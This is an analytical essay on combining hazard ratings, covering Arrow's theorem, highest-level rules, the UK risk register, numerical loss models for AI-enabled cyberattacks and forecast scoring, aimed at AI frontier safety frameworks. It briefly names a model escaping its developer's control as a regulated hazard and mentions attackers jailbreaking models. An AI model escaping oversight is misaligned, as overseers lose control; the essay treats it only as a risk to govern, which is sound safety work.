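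An anchor is less useful if the top level has no upper limit. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* (Rozell, 2015) gives the example of a scale for the share of people who fall ill after a biological attack, whose top category is anything above 20%. An agent that sickens 21% of people falls in the same category as one that sickens 90%. Rozell advises against giving two risks the same label if one is believed to be larger. Taken strictly, that would rule out most schemes with only a few levels, but the advice is sound for the top level, where the differences can be largest.

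### One definition of severe harm, two kinds of ability

OpenAI's framework defines severe harm the same way for every category, as at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This definition sets a minimum for the harm but leaves out its likelihood, so it isn't enough to compare risks across categories. The framework's levels describe abilities, such as helping novices with a known biological threat or removing bottlenecks to larger cyberattacks. To estimate the risk from either ability, someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model, how often they would succeed and how much harm they would do.

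Even with those estimates, the two hazards may be hard to compare. Suppose that crossing the High threshold in biology adds a 0.1% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, and crossing it in cybersecurity adds a 2% yearly chance of an attack that costs $200 billion. These invented figures give expected losses of 100 deaths and $4 billion a year. Which loss is larger depends on the dollar value assigned to a death.

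The US Department of Transportation has recently used a figure of about $13 million per death when assessing road projects. At that rate, the biological loss counts as $1.3 billion, and the cyber loss is about three times as large. Treating OpenAI's definition as an exchange rate, with 1,000 deaths as serious as $100 billion, would instead put each death at $100 million. The biological loss would then be $10 billion, which is larger than the cyber loss.

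OpenAI probably never meant its definition as an exchange rate. The threshold in its Frontier Governance Framework, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, would imply $20 million per death, a fifth of the rate implied by the definition. But anyone who ranks a deadly hazard against an expensive one uses some rate, even if they never state it.

A draft federal bill from Anthropic would apply the same threshold to biological weapons, cyberattacks and a model's escape from its developer's control. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the US government could block a model only if the danger from one of these hazards was near and "foreseeable" and the model might do over $1 billion in damage or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge that the model met this threshold.

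This bar is a better anchor than a pair of capability descriptions because it refers to harm, but it only separates the risks above it from those below. An attack that would cost $2 billion and an epidemic that would kill a million people are both above it. Unless the bill also specifies a probability for "foreseeable", a judge could treat a 1% chance and a 50% chance alike.

### Arrow's theorem with hazards as voters

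A company might try to do without an anchor by ranking its models separately for each hazard and then combining the rankings. This is formally the same as an election, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a famous theorem about elections in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951). Each voter ranks the options, and a rule turns those rankings into one overall ranking. With at least two voters and three options, no rule can meet all four of these conditions:

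- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives an overall ranking whatever rankings the voters submit.
- Pareto: if every voter ranks one option above another, the overall ranking does too.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always decide the result.

The philosopher Samir Okasha applied the theorem to the choice between scientific theories in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* (2011), with criteria such as accuracy and simplicity as the voters. Hazards can take the same place. Suppose a company ranks models A, B and C from most to least dangerous:

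| Hazard | Most dangerous | Middle | Least dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | A | B | C |
| Cybersecurity | B | C | A |
| Loss of control | C | A | B |

A is more dangerous than B on two of the three hazards, B is more dangerous than C on two, and C is more dangerous than A on two. Going by the majority of hazards therefore produces a cycle instead of a ranking. By Arrow's theorem, any other rule that uses only the rankings must also break at least one of the theorem's conditions. Whether that matters depends on how well those conditions suit hazards.

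The Pareto principle applies to hazards almost unchanged. If A is more dangerous than B on every hazard, A is more dangerous overall, as long as the list of hazards is complete and the hazards don't increase or reduce each other.

Unrestricted domain is harder to defend because facts determine how models rank on each hazard, whereas voters may want anything. If general ability drives all the hazards, the most able model will rank first on every one, and the rankings will not conflict over which model comes first. This no longer holds when developers treat the hazards differently, for example by removing biology texts from a model's training data while adding more computer code.

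In politics, the ban on dictators exists to be fair to voters. That reason doesn't apply to hazards, but the ban still makes sense because a dictator in Arrow's sense always decides. If biology were the dictator, a company would have to call A more dangerous than B because of a trivial difference in biology, even if B was vastly more dangerous in every other way. Few people would accept that. The company could still reasonably let biology decide most cases if it thought an epidemic could kill far more people than anything else on the list.

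Only part of Arrow's independence condition applies here. Adding a fourth model to the list shouldn't change whether A is more dangerous than B. But the condition also limits the rule to rankings, and a scale with written definitions contains more information than a ranking. A model is High in biology because it meets a description, whatever other models exist. The company can therefore write a table with an overall rating for every combination of levels, as the designers of the military grid did for likelihood and severity. Such a table never produces a circle and needs no dictator. It avoids Arrow's result because whoever fills it in supplies the comparison between hazards that the rankings lack, for example by deciding whether Critical in cybersecurity with High in biology is worse than the reverse.

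Arrow also required a complete ranking, which a safety manager may not need. She could leave A, B and C unranked and still know that a model more dangerous than all of them on every hazard should get the most protection.

In *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), Amartya Sen showed that measuring each person's welfare more finely does not remove Arrow's impossibility if nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. Likewise, replacing risk levels with separate scores from 0 to 100 for biology and cybersecurity would not help a company combine them. The company needs a way to compare the hazards, and the kind of comparison it can make determines which rules for combining them make sense.

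| What the company can compare across hazards | What it can do |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | Rank one option above another only if no hazard points the other way |
| Levels, such as whether High in one is worse than Medium in another | Go by the highest level |
| Amounts in a common unit | Add up the expected losses |

### One hazard or ten

Adding up is impossible with levels alone, and people who look only at the levels can lose sight of a total. Suppose a chemical company expects 0.2 accidents a year that would each kill 100 people, and its matrix turns red at 0.1 such accidents a year. The hazard is red. If the company lists its ten sites separately, each has an expected 0.02 accidents a year, and none is red. The company expects 20 deaths a year in both cases:

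0.2 × 100 = 20

10 × 0.02 × 100 = 20

The UK Ministry of Defence warns its project teams about this "accident splitting". It can happen unintentionally, since listing each site separately is natural. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would make all ten sites red, but listing a hundred parts of the plant separately would bring the rating down again.

A rule that the company must always rate the whole business would prevent the splitting, but a rival with only one site and an expected 0.09 accidents a year would not be red, even though its neighbours live with more than four times the risk of anyone near one of the ten sites. The company needs one figure for the danger to each neighbourhood and another for the total.

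Severity thresholds can also miss harm that adds up across incidents. The threshold in OpenAI's governance framework applies to each incident separately. If a model helped poisoners in a thousand separate crimes that killed three people each, 3,000 people would die without any incident reaching the threshold. Developers may have good reasons to leave ordinary crimes to other safety measures, but someone still has to track the total harm.

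The risk can also be split among companies. If ten developers each release a model with an independent 1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is nearly 10%. Each company could correctly assess its own risk at 1% and call it low.

### The highest-level rule

Many organisations summarise a list of hazards by the level of the highest-rated one. In OpenAI's 2023 framework, a model's overall score was its highest score in any of four categories. Future of Being Human's *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* lists the categories as cybersecurity, model autonomy, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

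The rule never lowers the overall level when one hazard gets worse, and it uses only the order of the levels. Listing the same hazard twice doesn't change the result, whereas a sum would count that hazard twice. But the levels must be on a common scale, because otherwise nobody can tell whether Medium in persuasion is higher than Low in biology.

The rule also gives the same result for one High as for three. OpenAI's published scores show the same effect at Medium. GPT-4o, from May 2024, was Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else, so it was Medium overall. The model behind deep research, a tool for long research tasks that OpenAI released in February 2025, was Medium in all four categories and overall. The company's release rule applied in the same way to both models, although the later one scored a level higher in three categories.

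If two models have the same highest level, the company can break the tie by comparing their second-highest levels, then their third, which ranks deep research above GPT-4o. This still requires only that the levels have a common order across hazards. But under this rule, no number of Medium hazards can outweigh one High hazard. Suppose Medium means 1 to 10 expected deaths a year and High means 10 to 100. A factory with one High hazard at 12 deaths a year ranks above a factory with three Medium hazards at 9 each, although the second has more than twice as many expected deaths.

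The same fault appears when people combine the factors behind a single threat. Rozell describes two imaginary bioterrorism agents, each scored from 1 to 6 for accessibility, transmissibility and virulence. One scores 3, 3 and 6 (Medium, Medium and High), and the other scores 4, 4 and 4 (all Medium). The first looks worse by its levels, but if the scores are real quantities that multiply, the second is worse, with a product of 64 against 54.

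The highest level is the right summary for one job, which is deciding how strong to make safeguards that protect against every hazard at once, such as the security that stops thieves from copying a model. That security has to be good enough for the worst thing a thief could do with the model, and a second hazard at the same level usually doesn't call for different security measures.

The overall level also depends on which hazards are on the list. GPT-4o was rated Medium overall only because of persuasion and would have been Low without that category. OpenAI later dropped persuasion, but Future of Being Human reports that much of the same subject returned in May 2026 as "harmful manipulation" in the governance framework. Nothing suggests that the danger had suddenly grown in between. The article identifies four filters that determine which risks stay in companies' own frameworks: measurability,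 severity, auditability and competitive cost. A hazard that is hard to measure may therefore be missing from the list, and no rule for combining levels can account for a hazard that isn't listed.

### Spending from the top of the list

Managers often rank hazards so they can deal with the worst first and work down the list until the money runs out. Cox argued in 2008 that the categories of a risk matrix cannot be used to allocate money effectively to countermeasures. His *What's Wrong with Hazard-Ranking Systems?* (2009) extended the argument to priority lists in general, including those that security agencies and environmental regulators use.

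One reason is that a single measure may reduce several hazards. Suppose a town has $3 million to spend. It expects to lose $1 million a year to flooding, which it rates High. Fires cost it $600,000 a year, power failures $500,000 and chemical leaks $400,000, and it rates all three Medium. Engineers propose three measures, with these yearly savings:

| Measure | Cost | Flooding | Fires | Power failures | Chemical leaks | Total |
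| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flood wall | $3 million | $600,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $600,000 |
| Backup generators | $2 million | $200,000 | 0 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Sprinklers | $1 million | 0 | $300,000 | 0 | 0 | $300,000 |

If the town starts with its worst hazard, it spends its whole budget on the wall and saves $600,000 a year. The generators and sprinklers together cost the same but save $1 million a year, partly because the generators keep the flood pumps and the chemical plant's cooling running. By choosing the wall, the town misses two-fifths of the savings it could have had, even though it ranked the hazards correctly and its estimates were exact.

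The town could have avoided the mistake by ranking the measures by total savings per dollar. Even that ranking fails when the value of one measure depends on another. Suppose a company can afford two of three equally priced measures. On their own, better password checks would prevent $10 million in losses, network monitoring $9 million and sprinklers $6 million. The ranking would select the first two, but they stop mostly the same break-ins, so together they prevent only $11 million, while password checks and sprinklers prevent $16 million. No single score for monitoring is right, because it prevents $9 million in losses on its own but only another $1 million once the password checks are in place.

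Cox's 2009 paper focuses on measures whose benefits are uncertain and correlated, meaning they tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose a health agency can fund two of three programmes, each of which will save 100 lives if it works. Two depend on the same scientific claim, which has a 60% chance of being true. The third has an independent 50% chance of working. The first two would rank highest on a priority list.

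| Programmes funded | Average lives saved | Chance of saving nobody |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The two that share a claim | 120 | 40% |
| One of those and the independent one | 110 | 20% |

Many people would give up ten lives on average to halve the chance of total failure. They can't identify that choice from a list that scores each programme separately, because the advantage comes from combining programmes. Cox recommended choosing the measures as a set, as investors do when they spread money across shares that don't rise and fall at the same time.

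This part of his argument depends on the agency's attitude to risk. If the agency cares only about the average number of lives saved, the list gives the right answer, since correlation doesn't affect an average. The flood wall and break-in examples are a stronger objection, because the list does worse in them even on average.

Deliberate attacks add another kind of dependence, because attackers can respond to protective measures. Rozell mentions the objection that estimates of terrorist risk cannot account for what terrorists know about the estimates. If a government protects the ten highest-ranked targets on its list, an attacker who can guess the list has a reason to choose the eleventh. The spending therefore changes the likelihoods, and the ranking is out of date once officials act on it.

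### The UK's National Risk Register

The British government's National Risk Register has for years put malicious risks, such as cyberattacks and terrorism, on the same matrix as non-malicious ones, such as floods and pandemics. It is one of the most ambitious attempts at a common scale. In the 2017 edition, as Sutherland and colleagues describe it, officials chose a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and assigned it one of the five likelihood bands from the pond example and one of five impact levels.

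Likelihoods can be compared across hazards if they cover the same period, since a 3% chance of a flood is then as likely as a 3% chance of a cyberattack. The 2023 edition assesses malicious risks over two years and other risks over five. If the published percentages refer to those whole periods, an attack in the 1–5% band can be up to 2.5 times as likely in a given year as a flood with the same percentage.

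Impact is much harder to compare, because a disaster can kill people, damage the economy and frighten the public to different degrees. Under government guidance from 2013, officials scored each scenario from 0 to 5 for deaths, illness or injury, social disruption, economic harm and psychological impact, then took the mean. A scenario that scores 5 for deaths and 1 for everything else averages 1.8, so it ranks below one that scores 2 for everything. If the top category were numbered 10 instead of 5, the deadly scenario would average 2.8 and rank higher. Rankings based on means of ordinal scores commonly depend on the choice of numbers in this way.

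The 2023 edition published bands for some of these effects. Its five levels cover 1–8 deaths, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and more than 1,000. For economic cost they run from millions of pounds through tens of millions, hundreds of millions and billions to tens of billions. These bands are a real improvement, since a reader can now see what officials count as equally serious. If "tens of millions" starts at £10 million, and so on, the borders between the levels imply these rates:

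| Border between levels | Deaths | Economic cost | Cost treated as equal to one death |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 8 | £10 million | £1.25 million |
| 2 and 3 | 40 | £100 million | £2.5 million |
| 3 and 4 | 200 | £1 billion | £5 million |
| 4 and 5 | 1,000 | £10 billion | £10 million |

The amount of money treated as equivalent to one death doubles from each border between levels to the next one up. This is probably a side effect of using fivefold steps for deaths and tenfold steps for money because those numbers are convenient, though someone who thinks mass deaths are especially terrible might defend it.

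Using worst-case scenarios also limits the comparison. A river might have a 1% chance of a flood that kills 50 people and a 0.1% chance of one that kills 1,500. These scenarios belong in different cells, and neither includes the whole risk from the river. If flood officials choose the milder scenario and pandemic officials choose a very severe one, the positions of the two hazards on the matrix will reflect different ideas of a "reasonable" worst case as well as a difference in risk.

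This matters less for the register's main purpose, helping local and national bodies prepare for emergencies. A planner can use a well-chosen scenario to estimate how many hospital beds or generators a bad flood would require, but the same scenario is a poor basis for deciding whether to spend the next £100 million on flood walls or vaccines.

### A common hazard scale for AI

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a US proposal from November 2026 that names no author, recommended a "common hazard scale" for advanced models. It says that AI has "no common measuring stick" and that a few powerful developers write their own standards with almost no oversight.

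The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Department of Energy's national laboratories and several defence, intelligence and health agencies would set the levels and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months. Federal examiners inside the companies would then check whether each model's safeguards matched its risk.

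A government-defined scale like this could make different companies' ratings comparable for a single hazard. Readers would no longer have to work out how Anthropic's CB-1 relates to OpenAI's High in biology. Making level 3 for biology equivalent to level 3 for cybersecurity would be harder.

The Department of Energy assigns nuclear facilities to hazard categories. A facility is in Category 1 if an accident could have significant consequences beyond the site, Category 2 if they could be significant on the site, and Category 3 if they could be significant only close to the accident. The assessment excludes any protection from safety equipment that might fail. The department's Standard 1027 sets threshold quantities of each radioactive material for Categories 2 and 3, based mainly on the radiation dose that a person at a set distance could receive from a release.

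The thresholds for different materials are all based on dose, so engineers can combine materials by dividing the amount of each by its threshold and adding the fractions. If a building holds 60% of the Category 3 threshold for one material and 50% of the threshold for another, the fractions add up to 1.1 and the building is in Category 3, although neither material alone would put it there. Engineers may divide a facility into separately rated parts only if no single accident could release material from more than one part. This rule prevents most of the splitting that was open to the chemical company.

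AI has no common quantity equivalent to dose for radioactive materials, so agencies can't divide a model's skill at writing exploits by a threshold, do the same for its knowledge of viruses, and add the results. They could base the levels on expected deaths or costs, but they would need estimates of how attackers behave as well as tests of the model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized other proposed rules for relying on evaluation methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control. It expected developing these methods to take several years, so six months seems very short.

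Real incidents would help check the lower levels of the scale, since AI models have already broken into companies' systems. But incidents can't yet show whether the highest levels are right. Baker Botts notes that none of those the leading laboratories have recently disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

The proposal's other model is the biosafety levels, which differ from the nuclear categories in two ways. They prescribe precautions instead of describing consequences, and their highest number, 4, is for the most dangerous work, while Category 1 is the worst nuclear category. An AI scale could include both a hazard level and a set of required safeguards, but it would need separate names for them to avoid the confusion that Anthropic removed from its own levels in 2024.

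The proposal leaves open whether a model would get one overall level or a separate level for each of the three hazards. With separate levels, the agencies could match safeguards to each hazard without deciding whether a cyberattack is worse than an epidemic, and a biological level 3 would not have to equal a cyber level 3. A single level would require a rule for combining the hazards. If that rule were to use the highest of the three levels, the agencies would have to decide which level in one hazard matches which level in the others.

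## Numerical alternatives and when levels are enough

If officials estimated the harm from cyberattacks and epidemics in the same unit, such as yearly deaths or dollars, they could add the estimates without having to match a level 3 in one with a level 3 in the other. Nobody knows these figures exactly, so in the method Krisper recommends in place of risk matrices, people estimate a plausible range for each quantity. A computer then simulates the outcomes, and the organisation compares the results with the risk it is willing to accept.

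### An orchard with two hazards

Suppose a fruit grower thinks frost damages her crop in 10% to 30% of years and costs her $100,000 to $1 million each time. She puts the yearly chance of a wildfire at 1% to 3%, and the loss at $1 million to $10 million. She treats all frequencies within a range as equally plausible and spreads the losses evenly on a logarithmic scale, so a frost loss of $100,000 to $200,000 is as likely as one of $200,000 to $400,000.

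A computer then simulates one year at a time. It picks a chance of frost from the grower's range, say 22%, and draws a random number to decide whether frost strikes. If frost strikes, the computer picks a loss. It repeats these steps for wildfire and adds the two losses. After 100,000 simulated years, the grower counts how many had a total loss above each amount. This is a Monte Carlo simulation, and a graph of the results is a loss exceedance curve. The curve falls from left to right because larger amounts are less likely to be exceeded.

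These are the long-run results if the two hazards are independent and each strikes at most once a year:

| Loss in one year | Frost | Wildfire | Both | Both, with sprinklers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More than $100,000 | 20% | 2% | 21.6% | 6.4% |
| More than $500,000 | 6.0% | 2% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| More than $1 million | 0 | 2% | 2% | 1.5% |
| More than $5 million | 0 | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
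| Average loss | $78,000 | $78,000 | $156,000 | $78,000 |

Frost and wildfire have the same expected loss, but only wildfire can cost her more than $1 million. The averages add up exactly, but the percentages don't because both hazards strike in some years. The simulation allows for this by adding the losses within each year.

The last column assumes that sprinklers cut the chance of frost damage by three-quarters and the chance of wildfire by a quarter. They save an average of $78,000 a year across both hazards, which she can compare with their cost. They protect her much less against the worst years. If she can accept a loss above $1 million only once in a hundred years, she also needs insurance or a firebreak.

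The table uses the average frequency from each range, which hides some of her uncertainty. If both frequencies are at the bottom of their ranges, the sprinklers save $39,000 a year, and if both are at the top, they save $117,000. They are worth buying in either case if they cost $30,000 a year. If they cost $60,000, the decision depends on the true frequencies, so she might want to study local fire records first.

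### From reactors to cyberattacks

Nuclear regulators once relied on the argument that physical barriers would contain any accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to show that meltdowns were sufficiently improbable. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of work by the research organisation SaferAI, describes what followed. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic probabilistic estimate of reactor risk. The report drew heavy criticism, and the Commission rejected part of it in 1979. But the report had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the major failures regulators had focused on, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 fitted this finding. The Commission later adopted a numerical benchmark for the chance of core damage of less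 than one in 10,000 per reactor per year.

SaferAI wants AI developers to make the same change. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out its general approach, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading state agencies. For each one they estimate

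expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Some numerical models break an attack's chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Every step must succeed, so small improvements in the chance of each one compound. An attack with five steps that each work 80% of the time succeeds 33% of the time. If AI raises each step to 90%, the attack succeeds 59% of the time.

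The starting values, for attackers who make little or no use of AI, come from threat reports, past cases and expert review. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers picked tasks of increasing difficulty from two sets of hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They asked cybersecurity experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Of the 43 experts they approached, nine took part. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again.

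Each attack type required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only one type, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight types, the researchers prompted an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different experts. A simulation then combined the estimates into a range of yearly losses in dollars.

According to these models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases, with the largest increase in amateur phishing. It lowered the expected damage in the other two, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The AI estimators predicted that the tools would hinder the attackers. They also gave narrower ranges than the starting estimates, which excluded some of the very large losses and lowered the average. At least part of the fall therefore came from how the estimators answered,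 so it isn't evidence that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

The estimates are very uncertain. For the one attack type that both groups assessed, the human experts' estimate of the increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI estimators'. The two groups' probabilities differed by under 6% on average, but the AI's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. In the human results, a few enormous losses accounted for much of the expected damage and pulled the average above the range containing the middle half of the simulated outcomes.

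Murray and colleagues recommend against using their exact figures for decisions. They also left out safeguards, on the grounds that determined attackers could still jailbreak the leading models. They could include safeguards by adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets unrestricted access. This would let them estimate how much a safeguard reduces risk, which they couldn't do with a capability level.

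GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* takes a similar approach to self-spreading programs that destroy data. It divides the risk into what attackers can do, what they are willing to do and the resulting damage. In a 2025 pilot survey, GovAI also asked cybersecurity experts and forecasters what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled attackers to write elite exploits. The median estimate of the chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. That range is too wide to support an exact budget, but even the lower end is a good reason for developers to test models for this ability.

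### Tests that leave out exposure and severity

Other researchers have adapted the nuclear industry's methods to AI without simulating losses. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, guides assessors through the ways a system could cause harm. Assessors choose a band for likelihood and another for severity, and record their evidence and assumptions. A report card then combines the estimates.

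Most AI safety tests supply only part of what such an assessment needs. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 such tests in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished degrees of harm, and only 14 of those gave a principled justification for the distinctions.

One proposed method is to multiply the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, failed to refuse 2.2% of requests about self-harm and 4.9% of hateful or toxic ones, about twice the rate. Hateful requests were also more common in a collection of real conversations, so the adjusted estimates were about 1 harmful exchange per 100,000 queries for self-harm and about 7 for hateful or toxic requests. These estimates depend on the test prompts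 resembling what people really ask, and they don't measure how bad each exchange is.

### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a direct limit on how much risk is acceptable. For example, a company might decide that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued that such thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and for now rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions.

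The company might estimate that 20 groups would attempt such an attack, each with a 0.01% yearly chance of success, for a combined chance of about 0.2%. If a model that can write exploits for known flaws raised each group's chance to 0.013%, the total would rise by 0.06 points, which is within the 0.1-point limit. If a model that can find new flaws by itself raised each group's chance to 0.03%, the total would rise by 0.4 points, which exceeds the limit. The company should therefore set its capability threshold between these two abilities. Testers can then check for an ability without estimating the number of attackers each time, and critics can see the assumptions behind the threshold. If the number of groups doubled, the company would know to reconsider the threshold.

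Somebody still has to choose the 0.1 points and the $10 billion. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, objected that Anthropic didn't rigorously justify the figures its original policy used to define a catastrophe. A developer could argue for a higher death threshold to get its system into a lower risk level. Koessler and colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set risk thresholds, which would at least take that choice away from the companies.

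### The dispute over false precision

The most basic objection to numerical estimates is that nobody has records of unprecedented disasters. Murray and colleagues describe a case their method can't handle well, in which unskilled hackers attack the control systems of a uranium-processing plant. If nobody makes such attacks today, the starting value is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI still gives zero. The researchers would have to guess the number of attackers without data.

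Records of even common crimes are poor because many victims don't report them. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* notes that if cybercrime already costs about $500 billion a year, a 20% increase due to AI would add $100 billion. Some companies say that much harm calls for extra safeguards, but the data are too incomplete to detect such a rise directly.

Unlike natural hazards such as frost, attackers and defenders also adapt. In the comments on SaferAI's summary, a critic, Fabien, pointed out that attacks could multiply once they became very profitable, and that defenders would spend more as their losses grew. Murray and colleagues' models treat the factors as independent and don't represent new defences in any detail. Fabien thought that asking experts directly for the total damage, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with epidemics, would produce better answers.

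SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when they answer a broad one, they may be imagining different attacks. It also wants to know which factors cause the most damage, so that defenders know where to act. But it conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit of narrower questions. If each of the four main factors could be as much as double or half its true value, their product could be up to 16 times too high or too low. SaferAI hopes to use both methods and compare them.

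A precise-looking result can hide how uncertain the estimate is. A newspaper may report "$4.2 billion" and leave out the range from $300 million to $40 billion. Defenders of numbers reply that a level rests on the same guesses without showing them. That is true of the rule attached to a level. A company that allows a model rated High to be sold with certain safeguards has assumed something about how many people would misuse the model and how much harm they would do, even if nobody wrote the assumption down.

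But the reply is wrong about the level itself. Testers can watch a model break into a browser without guessing how many criminals would use the model, so a capability rating needs fewer assumptions than an estimate of damage. Combining the two would make a fairly well-supported finding depend on a less certain one.

Numerical models don't show every guess either. Fabien argued that if experts agree on the narrow questions but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the answers. Publishing only the narrow estimates would then hide the main dispute. The modellers should also publish the experts' own totals so readers can see the gap.

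Numbers are therefore most useful when somebody has to add hazards or judge how much a safeguard has reduced risk, because levels can't do either. They are less useful when a company only has to decide whether to start testing or tighten security, since a rough judgement may be enough.

### Bands and marks for evidence

Some designs keep the words but define them numerically. If "possible" means a probability of 10% to 40%, two forecasters can tell whether they disagree, and people can later check the forecasts against what happened. A band also implies less precision than a single figure, though risks of 39% and 41% still get different labels.

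Another option is to rate the evidence separately. In its 2010 guidance to authors, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change distinguishes likelihood from confidence, which depends on how much good evidence there is and how well it agrees. AI developers could do something similar. In August 2026 OpenAI could have described Astra as "possibly Critical, limited evidence" and then changed only the evidence rating as test results came in. When Anthropic's rating of misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low", a separate evidence rating could have shown whether the evidence had become weaker.

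Even with the extra mark, a company needs a rule for what to do when a risk is severe but the evidence for it is weak. It might be tempted to treat weak evidence as a reason to wait.

### Scoring a matrix against the weather

Taggart and Wilke show how to check how well forecasters fill in a risk matrix. The forecaster chooses a likelihood band for each severity, and the scoring system treats each border between bands as a yes-or-no question, such as whether the chance of extreme flooding is at least 20%.

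The border should depend on the cost of each kind of mistake:

border = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In their invented river town, water above 6 metres cuts off a third of the residents. The townspeople consider a missed flood four times as bad as a false alarm, so the border is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. A forecaster gets 0.2 penalty points for putting the chance above the border when no such flood comes, 0.8 for putting it below when one does, and none for a correct answer.

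Under these penalties, a forecaster does best by answering honestly. If she believes the chance is 30%, answering "above" gives her an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, while "below" gives her 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If she believes it is 10%, the averages are 0.18 for "above" and 0.08 for "below", so she should answer "below".

The full score adds up the penalties for every border in every column. Taggart and Wilke give an example for rain in Sydney, with borders at 10%, 40% and 70%:

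| Rainfall in 24 hours | Forecast | Result | Penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Over 100 mm | 40–70% | Happened | 0.3, for staying below 70% |
| Over 150 mm | 10–40% | Didn't happen | 0.1, for going above 10% |
| Over 200 mm | 10–40% | Didn't happen | 0.1, for going above 10% |

The total is 0.5. A forecast that put all three probabilities below 10% would have scored 1.8, because the rain passed 100 mm and that forecast was on the wrong side of all three borders in the first row. A service can also give some borders more weight. The river town, for example, weights the evacuation decision ten times as heavily as the decision about detour signs.

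Taggart and Wilke tested the score, where lower is better, on a million simulated days of hot weather. A forecaster with good information averaged 0.066, one with poorer information 0.188, and one who never warned 0.418. Two others had the same information as the first, but one warned too readily and the other too reluctantly, and both averaged 0.069. Bad judgement about when to warn therefore worsened the score, but bad information worsened it much more.

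Taggart and Wilke also scored real forecasts for Tropical Cyclone Jasper, which hit Queensland in December 2023, against 177 rain gauges. On the last day, under most choices of weights, one detailed computer forecast scored worse than never warning. The ranking of the forecasts depended on the weights, so they insist that a service choose the weights in advance.

A weather service can check thousands of forecasts against outcomes in a season, but catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts this way. If one expert gives an epidemic a 1% yearly chance and another gives it 5%, it would take 56 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the first estimate by ten to one. AI developers could instead score forecasts of more frequent events, such as whether outsiders will find a serious jailbreak within a month of a release. A good record on jailbreaks would be some reason to trust the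 same people's forecasts of rarer harms, though not a strong one.

### When a coarse level is enough

The same river town closes its primary school when the chance of the water rising above 4 metres is more than 25%, because a missed flood is three times as bad there as a needless closure. The head teacher needs to know only whether the forecast is above or below 25%, since she would close the school at either 30% or 80%.

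A single border works well here partly because mistakes near it do little harm. If a needless closure counts as 1 unit of harm and a missed flood as 3, the border belongs at a 25% chance of flooding. At 24%, closing the school causes 0.76 units of harm on average and staying open causes 0.72, so a forecaster who wrongly reports 26% adds only 0.04 units. But if somebody had put the border at 50% because it was a round number, the school would stay open at 40%, causing 1.2 units of harm on average instead of 0.6.

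A coarse risk level is enough for one decision about one hazard if the border between levels lies where the best action changes and the forecaster can tell which side of it the risk is on. A different decision, such as whether to evacuate a town, has different costs and needs its own border. A town choosing between flood protection and a new fire engine needs numerical estimates.

An AI developer could reasonably use one capability level to decide when to protect a model against theft by well-equipped criminals. The developer couldn't use that level alone to decide how many customers should have access, because that depends on how well the safeguards work and what the customers would do. Even a well-placed boundary between levels may need to move. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that an advanced cyber capability today may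 become ordinary defensive practice later. A developer could record the tradeoffs and assumptions behind each boundary and reconsider it when they change.
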